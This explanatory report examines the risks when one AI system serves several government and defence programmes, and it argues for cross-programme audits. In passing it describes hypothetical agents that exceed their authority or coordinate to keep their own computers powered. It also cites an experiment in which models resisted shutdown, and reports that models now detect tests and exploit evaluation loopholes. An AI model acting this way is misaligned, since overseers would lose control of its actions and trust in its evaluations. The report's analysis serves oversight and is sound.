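# One AI system in several government and defence programmes: coordination risks and the case for cross-programme audit

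## What does it mean for one AI system to serve several government programmes?

A cross-programme audit is an independent examination of one AI system across all the government programmes that use it. A programme is a government activity with its own budget, purpose and responsible institution, such as a weather service, a benefits office or a naval supply chain. The case for such an audit is that a few companies train the general-purpose AI models that scientific, civil and military bodies now use, but each body approves and supervises only its own use.

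Several things could go wrong when one AI system serves several government programmes. Capability pooling occurs when information, permissions or skills from several programmes are combined and together allow more than any one programme approved. Correlated failure occurs when several programmes fail together because they share a component. Cross-programme coordination occurs when copies of an AI system in different programmes act towards a common end that none of the institutions set. Governments demonstrably share models, suppliers and platforms, and experiments give some indication of how copies of a model behave together, but a single AI agent that holds powers from several institutions at once remains hypothetical.

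### The basic terms, with an invented example

In an invented example, three institutions in one country use the same AI model. A national research laboratory, under the science ministry, uses it to run simulations of how metals and electrical insulation age. A grid operator, under the energy ministry, uses it to schedule maintenance on power lines and transformers. A logistics command, under the defence ministry, uses it to plan which fuel and spare parts go to which military depots, and when.

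The model is the trained network. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that official definitions often blur the line between a model and the system around it. To sharpen it, they defined a model as its architecture and its trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed after release. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Standing instructions and searchable databases therefore belong to the system. The laboratory and the logistics command can run identical models inside very different systems.

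The distinction between a model and the service built on it matters for repairs. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train it, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been in the model. Similarly, the grid operator could correct a fault by rewriting its own instructions while leaving the fault in place at the other two institutions.

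An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, memory and access. The grid operator might run hundreds. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it plan, act through tools and respond to the results in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature. An agent can enter a maintenance schedule into the operator's calendar, notice a clash and revise the plan, whereas a model without the loop would hand the schedule to an engineer.

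An agent's principal is the person or institution it acts for, here the laboratory, the operator or the command. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that one institution has given an AI system. A permission is a right to read data, use a tool or change a system. Permissions can exceed the mandate. For example, an agent that schedules repairs may hold a login that also gives access to the switching controls. When an agent starts other agents, they should generally receive only part of its authority.

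Counting AI systems is harder than these definitions suggest. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself, enlists models from other companies to speed up an internet connection, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The paper separates the problem of tying each action to a responsible human from the problem of working out which instances pursue the same goals and so behave as one actor. Knowing that instances share weights is not enough to solve the second problem.

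Arbel and colleagues cite a shutdown experiment by the research group Palisade as a sign that some models give weight to the survival of their copies. When Palisade told models that the machine held their only copy, resistance to shutdown rose among those that had already resisted. This is weak support, because the same message also said that the model would never run again.

### Four senses of "one system"

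"The same AI" can describe four arrangements, and the risks differ between them.

In the loosest arrangement, each institution runs a separate copy of the same model on its own computers. Nothing passes between the copies, and each institution decides when to install a new version. But the copies share the same training, which creates what Reid and colleagues call a model monoculture, in which they have the same blind spots and tend to make the same errors. American policy encourages this kind of sharing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) tells agencies to share custom-developed models and weights across the government, with exceptions for law, security, contracts and risks to an agency's work. It also tells them to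 reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. That saves money, but agencies that share a model can then also share a mistaken assessment of it.

A common supplier links many agencies even if they use different products, because the same staff maintain those products and one company decision can change them all. Some agency data may also reach the company. OMB advises agencies to write contracts that forbid vendors from training commercial products on government data without express permission, so the protection depends on the contract terms.

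Several agencies on a shared platform log in to the same service, which separates them with accounts and access settings rather than separate machines. The software around the model has to enforce this separation, because developers typically train language models for one user in one context, and the models do not reliably keep different principals' information apart. Reid and colleagues call it context leakage when data from one principal's work appears in another's.

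The tightest arrangement is one agent that keeps its memory from task to task and holds permissions from several institutions. There is no documented case of this in government, although governments already have the three looser arrangements. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several of its own business functions. Their sample included only some firms and no defence bodies, so it does not rule out a government exception, but it suggests that an agent with permissions from several institutions would be well ahead of ordinary practice.

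The arrangements can also overlap, as when three agencies use one model from one supplier on one platform. A platform could become more like a persistent agent through small changes, such as a memory feature that spans accounts or a connector to a second agency's files.

| | Separate copies | Common supplier | Shared platform | One persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same at first; versions may diverge | Same or closely related | Usually the same | The same |
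| Updates | Each institution installs its own | Supplier can change all at once | Platform operator can change all at once | One change affects every mandate |
| Data | Separate | Separate, though some may reach the supplier | One service, with access controls between agencies | Joined wherever the agent has access |
| Memory | Separate | Separate | Separate while the settings hold | Joined |
| Permissions | Separate | Separate; supplier staff may reach several agencies | Separate accounts; administrators may span them | Joined |
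| Capability pooling | Low: someone must carry data across | Low, except at the supplier | Moderate: a leak or wrong setting is enough | High: part of the design |
| Correlated failure | Yes, through shared flaws | Yes, also through a bad update | Yes, also through an outage or break-in | Yes, also through corrupted memory |
| Cross-programme coordination | Only without direct contact | Much the same | Easier if instances share files or messages | Easiest: one agent acts in every programme |
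| Status | Documented | Documented | Documented | Hypothetical |

The risk ratings follow from what each arrangement joins together. They are not incident rates.

In the invented example, pooling would combine the laboratory's simulations, which predict when a transformer will fail, with the grid operator's records of which transformers are weakest and the supply plan's depot locations. Together, these would yield a list of the substations whose loss would halt military supply. No institution asked for that list, and the defence ministry would surely classify it. With separate copies of the system, somebody would have to move the data between them, whereas a persistent agent would have all of it in one memory.

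Correlated failure does not require contact between instances of the model. Suppose the model underestimates how fast old insulation decays. The laboratory then reports lifetimes that are too long, the grid operator postpones replacements, and the command stocks too few spares. Ample spares would ordinarily limit the harm from a bad maintenance plan, but here the same mistake affects both the stock and the plan.

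Coordination is harder to picture and to prove. For example, the grid agent might keep moving power cuts away from the district that houses the model's computers, while the supply agent keeps sending generator fuel there first. Each decision might fall within the agent's mandate. This would be cross-programme coordination if the two agents were working together to keep the model running, a goal nobody set, but not if both had only reacted to the same storm forecast. Reid and colleagues list the second case as a risk in its own right, because many agents can reach the same decision from common signals without any contact.

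### Why approval stops at the programme's edge

The United States is a convenient example because it publishes its approval rules in some detail. A senior official must authorise a federal computer system before it goes into service. NIST, the US standards agency, has defined this authorisation as a decision to operate the system and explicitly accept the risk to the organisation, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The decision covers everything within the *system boundary*, which NIST's online glossary defines as all the components the official authorises, excluding the separately authorised systems to which they connect. The official therefore accepts some risk on behalf of outsiders without authorising their systems.

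OMB's 2025 memorandum requires a second approval for AI, which covers the use case rather than the model. The White House list of memoranda still included it in June 2026, with no successor. The strict rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or similar interests. The agency must test such a use before deployment and write an assessment of its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in the development looks for gaps, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and reassess it after any significant modification. Limited pilots can skip these steps if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive individual requirements in writing.

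There is a sound reason for keeping all this inside one agency. OMB wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept risk, preferably those who answer for the result. An engineer at the grid operator understands transformers and can stop the scheduler, but has no authority over a supply depot and probably no clearance to read its plans. However, the triggers for reassessment also concern the agency's own application and the context of its use, so if the logistics command adopted the same model next year, the grid operator would not ordinarily have to revisit its approval.

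Even if the three invented institutions were American, they might not all follow the same rules. The memorandum excludes most uses of AI for basic or applied research, and contractor-run laboratories that do national defence research, so it might not cover the simulations. It would cover a maintenance scheduler at a federal power agency, and the agency would have to presume the scheduler high-impact if it controlled safety-critical functions. It would not cover the supply planner if the planner were part of a national security system. Those systems follow separate policies, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports a presidential directive of June 2026 that presses for faster adoption and closer partnerships with AI companies.

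Agencies do share some information about their AI systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit an inventory of their AI uses, including AI that third parties built or bought for them. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt. A council of chief AI officers coordinates AI work between agencies and shares templates and technical resources, but it does not cover national security systems, and its listed duties do not include approving anything. In the example, an official at the centre could find the grid scheduler in the inventory but not the supply planner.

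### How an audit differs from testing and monitoring

Testing before release tries a system out under controlled conditions. The grid operator might run its agent on a simulated winter and check whether any schedule cuts power to a hospital. Under OMB's rules, an agency that cannot inspect the model itself may query the service and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. Such tests have become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment.

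Once the system is at work, staff or software monitor its actions day by day and step in when something looks wrong, such as a schedule that takes two neighbouring lines out of service. The people who run the programme also run the monitoring, using their own records. Reid and colleagues note that logs, identity records and monitoring tools normally stop at the organisation's boundary and are not compatible with those of other organisations.

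An audit is a periodic examination by someone independent of the people who built or run the system. The auditor compares evidence with a stated standard, including evidence about the testing and monitoring, such as whether the hospital test resembled a real winter, whether anyone read the alerts, and whether the agent's permissions still matched its mandate. The reviewer in the American process has some of this independence, but works within the same agency and comments before the risk is accepted. A cross-programme auditor would need access to the model versions, permissions and action logs of the laboratory, the grid operator and the logistics command in order to compare them. None of the three can now demand these records from the others.

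## Where do government and defence programmes already share AI systems?

The best-documented examples are American. The Energy Department runs an AI platform for science that 20 federal agencies, including the Defense Department, have joined. The Defense Department also has its own platform, which more than half its personnel have used, and has agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The government's purchasing agency offers models from several of these companies to every federal agency.

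### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), telling the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, an integrated AI platform for American research. The department owns 17 national laboratories and includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. Under the order, the platform combines supercomputers, federal and private datasets, scientific models, robotic laboratories, and AI agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research tasks.

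The order gave the Energy Secretary 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies. It also requires agencies that join the mission to use the platform for research on an agreed list of national challenges.

On 22 July 2026 the administration announced which agencies would join the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the number at more than 15, and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) puts it at 20. The total partly depends on whether bureaus inside larger departments count separately. The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), also gives 20 and lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions. MeriTalk reported that the White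 House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that Genesis would be "the central hub for the entire federal government" for AI in science. The Defense Department, one of the larger contributors, was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop.

Several challenges combine data from different agencies. In one, researchers will study chronic disease by linking the health department's long-term patient studies with the Environmental Protection Agency's records of chemical exposure. Another brings together six agencies, including the Defense Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to detect biological threats from genetic, clinical, environmental and public data. The agencies have agreed to combine their data, but they may not have agreed to every use that the combined data would allow.

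According to the Department of Energy, the Genesis teams are turning scientific data from NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, into connected resources and building its research facilities into the platform. NNSA also takes part in at least three challenges. With the Defense Department, it plans to use "agentic workflows", or sequences of tasks that agents carry out, to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. It will also use AI to qualify new materials for the nuclear arsenal and to trace nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source. The White House announcement does not specify whether the weapons work will run on the same copies of models as the medical research.

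FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a recorded demonstration from the July summit. A user signs in once with their institution's login, then picks a model through a "Model Access Gateway" and generates a key to use it. The platform also offers simulation agents and laboratory datasets, and users can connect their own tools. This is a shared platform, one of the four senses of "one system". Laboratories, universities and companies all enter it through the same sign-on.

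### What the order requires on access, security and oversight

The order assigns most access and security duties to the Energy Secretary, who must run the platform in line with federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The Secretary must also set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, and hold outside collaborators to uniform rules on data access. The order only encourages agencies that contribute data to adopt security measures that match the risk. None of these provisions distinguishes between a human user and an agent acting for one.

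The order provides for oversight through an annual report from the Energy Secretary to the President, sent through the science adviser and the director of OMB. The report must cover the platform's status and capabilities, progress in connecting the laboratories and other partners, user engagement, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further authority the mission needs. The order does not require it to cover errors, security incidents or the conduct of agents. Existing legal powers remain intact, so anyone who can already audit a participating agency still can, but the order does not assign anyone to examine the platform independently across all its users.

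The omission matters more because OMB's 2025 memorandum excludes most research uses of AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

### Agents in the national laboratories

The Energy Department has already deployed AI agents across its laboratories and is working towards a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has described an "Internet of Science" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

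Commercial suppliers are part of this effort. In December, EnergyNow (2025) reported that OpenAI had signed a memorandum to put its models into laboratory research, and that Anthropic would supply its Claude models along with engineers to help build agents. According to GovCIO's *DOE National Labs Launch New AI Tools for Operational Efficiency*, Amazon Web Services helped develop an AI system that troubleshoots equipment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion research.

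*AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, describes the platform's design. Grisham, of Sandia National Laboratories, co-leads the platform's data team. The slides show a group of specialised agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments, set up simulations, operate a robotic laboratory and analyse the results. The agents use language models, some in a commercial cloud and some on the laboratories' own machines.

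Under this design, dataset owners keep control over access to their data, and the system has three security tiers, labelled green, yellow and red. That should limit pooling, since an agent could not read everything on the platform. But the platform could also store the agents' reasoning and results to improve later answers and refine the models. Conclusions that an agent drew from restricted data might then reach another project, unless the restrictions on the data also applied to the conclusions.

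Grisham's list of unsolved problems includes "human vs agentic access", which presumably means whether an agent should be able to reach everything its user can. It also includes "mosaic effects", in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined, as in the invented example's list of vital substations. The slides list risk assessment frameworks for these problems as further work. They predate the July expansion, so the team may have made progress since, but they show that the platform's own builders regard pooling as a real problem.

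Genesis also covers infrastructure, so far mainly through simulation, planning and evaluation. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads GridFM 2.0, a project to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE will evaluate agents that help secure power grids, water systems, telecommunications and health care, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Neither project gives an agent control of a working grid.

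### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. Service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models there for sensitive but unclassified work. The platform began with Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

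Before GenAI.mil opened, about 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI. By May 2026, 1.3 million had used the platform, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and by June the total was 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) put the total at 1.7 million out of about 3 million personnel, with roughly 500,000 using AI almost every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, which came from a senior official. The two September figures are hard to reconcile, because the platform cannot have had more users in one week than in total. One may be out of date, or may count something other than individual people.

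Personnel can also build their own agents without coding. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and can serve a whole team. By mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the tool became available, personnel had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had been used about eleven times. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many others were probably little more than experiments.

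By May the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents. The U.S. Air Force's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* calls them "narrow, task-specific assistants", which fits the department's own examples, such as drafting reports after an operation or analysing financial data. In September the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and maps their workflows.

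GenAI.mil is also a shared platform, which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all adopted as their preferred AI system for general use. Unlike Genesis, it serves a single department, which could in principle supervise all of it. It is also beginning to take in data from older systems. In June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced, in *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026), that data from a defence policy search tool was moving to the platform, starting with Gemini. Policy documents are fairly safe to move first, but if logistics or personnel records followed, a badly configured agent could expose much more.

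### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, so some early reports mention only seven companies (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of Grok.

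The department sorts cloud services by "impact level". GenAI.mil operates at level 5, for sensitive unclassified data. The new agreements cover level 6, for classified data, and level 7, which includes top-secret material (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

These are agreements to deploy, and some of the companies may not have deployed anything yet. When the department announced them, it was unclear which companies already had full authorisation for the classified networks. In July, US senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to the Defense Secretary that Reflection had not yet released a model publicly. In September, James Mazol, a senior research official, still spoke of extending the most advanced models to secret, top-secret and special-access networks as a future step.

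The department has not published the contract terms, beyond stating that they allow "lawful operational use". In the letter, Warren (2026) requested the full terms and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies and what safeguards they contained. Warren also asked how the department chooses a model for a particular use and how it compares suppliers' models. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether, for example, a company that finds a fault on one network must warn the users of another.

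Classified networks are separate from ordinary ones, so each network would presumably run its own copy of a model. Several programmes would then have separate copies from the same supplier. The department says it wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, called reliance on a single partner "irresponsible".

### Government-wide purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, has made the same products cheap for nearly all the rest of government. GSA lists its current terms on its *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's newer name for AI). In late November 2026, a federal agency could buy Gemini for 47 cents, Grok for 42 cents and the search assistant Perplexity for 25 cents. These prices are per agency, not per person. ChatGPT came with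 a 50% discount on usage charges until December 2028, and Claude with a 40% discount until January 2029. State, local and tribal governments can also use the ChatGPT and Claude deals.

The GSA's OneGov deals have kept growing. Anthropic's has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*), and Google renewed its own in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). These deals show what agencies can buy, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they use. On their own, they show only that these companies are shared suppliers.

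GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can test and compare models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI without managing a separate environment for each (FedTech, 2025). Fifteen agencies were piloting it and many more were on a waiting list, according to budget documents quoted in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

GSA advises buyers to save money by relying on a security authorisation that another agency has already granted to a cloud service. A mistake in that authorisation can then pass from one agency to the next, as can a mistake in a shared assessment of AI performance.

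### The same suppliers in different programmes

The table compares the suppliers across four kinds of government work. The last row lists the Energy Department as a supplier because other agencies use the platform it built.

| Supplier | Research | Infrastructure | Administration | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EnergyNow: models in national laboratories | – | GSA: discounted ChatGPT | Vincent: ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Department of War: classified agreement |
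| Google | – | – | GSA: low-cost Gemini | Vincent: Gemini on GenAI.mil. Department of War: classified agreement |
| Anthropic | EnergyNow: Claude, and engineers to build agents | – | GSA: discounted Claude | DefenseScoop: earlier classified use, through Palantir |
| SpaceX, including xAI | – | – | GSA: low-cost Grok | Vincent: Grok on GenAI.mil. Department of War: classified agreement |
| Amazon Web Services | GovCIO: troubleshooting at a fusion facility | – | – | Department of War: classified agreement |
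| Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | – | – | – | Department of War: classified agreements |
| Meta | – | – | FedTech: models on USAi | – |
| Perplexity | – | – | GSA: low-cost search assistant | – |
| Energy Department | FedScoop: models, agents and data for research teams | Department of Energy: grid simulations | – | White House: planned workflows for weapon components |

A dash is weak evidence that a supplier is absent. For example, the Energy Department's gateway offers a choice of models, but FedScoop's account of the demonstration does not name them. The infrastructure column is the emptiest because descriptions of the grid and water projects name the laboratories and agencies in charge but not the companies whose models they use. An auditor could not tell from these descriptions whether a grid project and a military planner shared a model.

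OpenAI has the widest documented use, covering research, administration and military work. These three areas may not use identical models, because the military product is a special edition called ChatGPT Mil and customers may run different versions. It is therefore safest to say only that they share a supplier.

Britain's health service and Ministry of Defence also share a supplier, Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from many sources. NHS England chose a group led by Palantir in November 2023 to build a data platform, and the ministry announced a strategic partnership with the company in September 2025. The contracts do not in themselves connect patient records to military data.

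### Does one agent already work for several institutions?

None of the official documents or news reports on these programmes describes a single persistent agent that combines permissions from several institutions. The agents on GenAI.mil serve one department and mostly have narrow tasks. The GSA deals give many agencies the same products but don't make one agency's agent work for another. An agent with combined permissions could still exist in secret, particularly on classified networks, where the department would have little reason to announce it.

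The Genesis Mission comes closest to sharing one AI system across government and defence programmes. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the platform as a single, coordinated system, and Grisham calls for "holistic workflows across boundaries" in his slides. However, he also divides the work among many specialised agents and lets data owners control access. An agent on the platform would be persistent only if its memory and permissions spanned agencies such as the health department and the nuclear weapons agency. The executive order does not forbid this. It would require the Energy Secretary to describe the platform's capabilities in the annual report to the President, but not to notify the other agencies on the platform.

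## Can programmes that are each safe become unsafe together?

Programmes that are each safe can become unsafe together, because each institution approves an AI system for what it does inside one programme, and two approved systems can combine to do something that neither institution considered. Computer security researchers identified several versions of this problem between the 1970s and the early 1990s, as organisations began to share and connect their computers. In recent experiments, AI agents combined information and passed it on where it did not belong, but the experiments used constructed scenarios rather than working government systems.

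Capability pooling can involve information, permissions or skills. In the invented example, the list of vital substations came from pooled information, and no single piece was as sensitive as the list.

An agent that can read in one programme and act in another combines the permissions of both. Suppose one mandate lets an agent read the logistics command's movement plans and another lets it edit the grid operator's outage schedule. The agent sensibly moves planned power cuts away from the depots that will load fuel next Thursday. But the operator publishes its planned outages, so anyone who compares the new notice with the old one can tell that something is about to happen at those depots.

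Skills pool when a model learns something in one programme that it can use in another. Instances do not usually learn from each other's work, because that work leaves the weights unchanged. But an institution can train its copy further and share the result, as OMB encourages American agencies to do, or agents can save successful methods where other agents will find them. If the laboratory trained its model to predict transformer failures from a few load readings, and the grid operator installed that version, the scheduling agent could tell which transformers would fail first under strain, even though its data, permissions and instructions had not changed since the operator approved it.

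The evidence for the skills route is the weakest. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents might acquire collective capabilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. This warning is closely related, but it concerns agents that interact, whereas a model's weights can also carry a skill without any contact between agents.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual defence against excessive access is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Computer scientists set it out in the 1970s. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. The grid operator's agent, for example, would get the maintenance records and the calendar but not the switching controls.

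The principle depends on how the job is defined, and each institution defines only its own. A persistent agent working for all three institutions would need the permissions for all three jobs. A reviewer at one institution could confirm that every permission granted there was necessary and still not know what the agent could do with its other permissions. Another principle from the same period is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because each one is a possible path for information between them. A shared AI platform is a large mechanism of this kind.

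A program with well-chosen permissions can still use them on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

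Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when the company later gave the compiler an extra permission. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's remedy was to replace general permissions with tokens that identify a particular file and authorise its use. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, which they did not have.

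An AI agent with several principals is in much the same position as the compiler. The problem can also arise between agents, when one that lacks a permission asks another that has it, and the second treats the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible, because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In the invented example, the laboratory's agent might ask the grid agent to take an old transformer out of service on Tuesday so that it can get readings. The grid agent is permitted to schedule equipment for maintenance, and the request looks like maintenance. If the grid agent complied, the laboratory would have disconnected part of the grid without permission.

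Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the authority that one agent passes to another and checking that authority again before every privileged action. The check is fairly straightforward inside one organisation, which knows who may ask for what. It is harder between institutions, because the grid operator would need an up-to-date record of what the laboratory's agent may request. If the agents act through a shared login, records may not even show which institution an action served.

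### When past access limits later access

Ordinary permissions do not depend on what a user has already read. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised a rule from the financial industry under which access does depend on this. An analyst who advises one oil company must not see a competitor's confidential files, although the analyst may be free to choose which company to advise.

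Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a dataset, and put the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". The computer records every file that each user opens, and grants access to another file only if it is in a dataset the user has already opened, or in a conflict class where the user has opened nothing. If the system holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B, a new analyst may start with any of them. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open Bank A's, because the banks form a different class, but can no longer open Oil Company B's.

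Information can still leak indirectly. One analyst may work on Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's file, the second can read them there, though neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a second rule, that a user may write to a dataset only if the user cannot read sensitive information in any other dataset. They prove that under both rules a company's sensitive information never leaves its own dataset, although a version that conceals the company's identity can circulate freely.

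The idea fits capability pooling well, because the danger comes from the combination. Someone could place the transformer records and the depot locations in one conflict class, so that an agent with access to one could not open the other after reading the first. A single agent could then not serve the whole arrangement, because the rule requires at least as many users as the largest class has datasets.

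The writing rule is severe, however. An analyst with two clients could not write to either client's files, and an agent that had to read from two programmes could not record its results in either. It is also unclear what counts as the user when an AI system accesses the files. Brewer and Nash insist that the access history belongs to the person rather than to each program the person runs, because otherwise someone could use two programs to read files on both sides of the wall. Every new instance of a model starts with a clean history, which is reasonable if the instances share no memory. If they do share memory, the access history has to follow it.

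A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to draw up the classes. It is widely known which oil companies compete, but only someone who knows about both transformer records and depot locations can tell whether the two conflict.

### The cascade problem

Military computer security has a similar problem, but with grades of secrecy instead of competing clients. In the 1980s, a US military system could hold data of several grades if officials judged that it would keep the grades apart well enough. The *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*, US government guidance from 1990, describes two such systems. System A handles Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least Secret clearance. System B handles Secret data and the next grade down, Confidential, and all its users have at least Confidential clearance. A link between the systems carries only Secret data, which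 both may hold.

An attacker can still get Top Secret information to a user with Confidential clearance. Malicious software in System A relabels the information as Secret. The link then carries it to System B, as it would any Secret file, and malicious software there relabels it as Confidential. Officials accepted the risk of the first relabelling when they approved System A, and the risk of the second when they approved System B. But they did not approve either system to separate Top Secret from Confidential, which would have required stronger protection.

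*The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) gives a way to measure this. Each possible leak has a risk index, which is higher the further the information falls. Each system has a penetration resistance, which is the highest risk index it is strong enough to withstand. If a fall of one grade counts as one point, Systems A and B each have a resistance of one. Millen cautiously assumes that a path is only as hard to attack as the strongest single system along it, so the path through both also has a resistance of one. The information falls two grades along that path, which is more than its resistance, so there is a cascade. The cascade would disappear if either system were strong enough to handle all three grades.

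Millen's assumption may be too pessimistic, because the attacker has to defeat both systems and make their software cooperate. Both Millen and the guideline cite an argument by the researcher T. M. P. Lee that two systems with independent flaws might together be about as hard to break as one system of the next strength up. But Lee also remarked that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. Two systems may have the same flaw, particularly if they run the same operating system. This caveat applies to AI too, because a trick that gets one agent to release information may well work on another built on the same model.

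An AI cascade might happen even without an attacker. In the outage example, suppose the logistics command and the grid operator have separate agents. The command's agent turns a secret movement plan into an unclassified request for reliable power on Thursday. The grid agent turns the request into a new outage schedule, which the operator publishes. Each agent has done its job, but the secret has reached the public in two steps. Agents might also cooperate on purpose, but the cascade does not depend on it.

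According to the guideline, a system's managers cannot rule out a cascade by looking only at their direct connections. They need a "global view of the network", including the approved range of every system on it. A cascade can also travel on tapes that staff carry by hand from one computer to another, an example Millen mentions. Millen argued that if such transfers were routine, they could be a reason to analyse unconnected computers for cascades too. This was a reply to people who said that nobody needed to worry about cascades in networks because nobody worried about them between unconnected computers.

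### How many combinations does nobody review?

Three programmes that each grant their AI systems 20 permissions have 60 permissions in all, which form 60 × 59 ÷ 2, or 1,770, possible pairs. Each programme's reviewer can examine the 20 × 19 ÷ 2, or 190, pairs within that programme, making 570 across the three. The other 1,200 pairs, or 68%, combine permissions from different programmes, and no single reviewer is responsible for examining them.

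The proportion rises with the number of programmes, from 51% for two programmes of this size to 90% for ten. It also rises when a danger needs more than two ingredients, as the list of vital substations does. The 60 permissions form 34,220 sets of three, and 90% of those span more than one programme.

These figures count unreviewed combinations of permissions, most of which are harmless. Permission to read a weather forecast and permission to book a meeting room are no more dangerous together than apart, and a second permission to read the same public map adds nothing to the first. Many other pairs are never combined, because no agent holds both permissions and nothing produced with one reaches an agent that holds the other.

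A reviewer could therefore shorten the list. Suppose that in each programme, four of the 20 permissions allow an agent to read sensitive data, and another three allow it to change something important, such as a schedule or an order. An agent could read in one programme and act in another in six ways (laboratory to grid, grid to laboratory and so on), each with 4 × 3 pairs, which makes 72. Another 3 × 4 × 4, or 48, pairs would allow it to read sensitive data in two programmes. That leaves 120 of the 1,200 pairs, which a small team could examine by hand.

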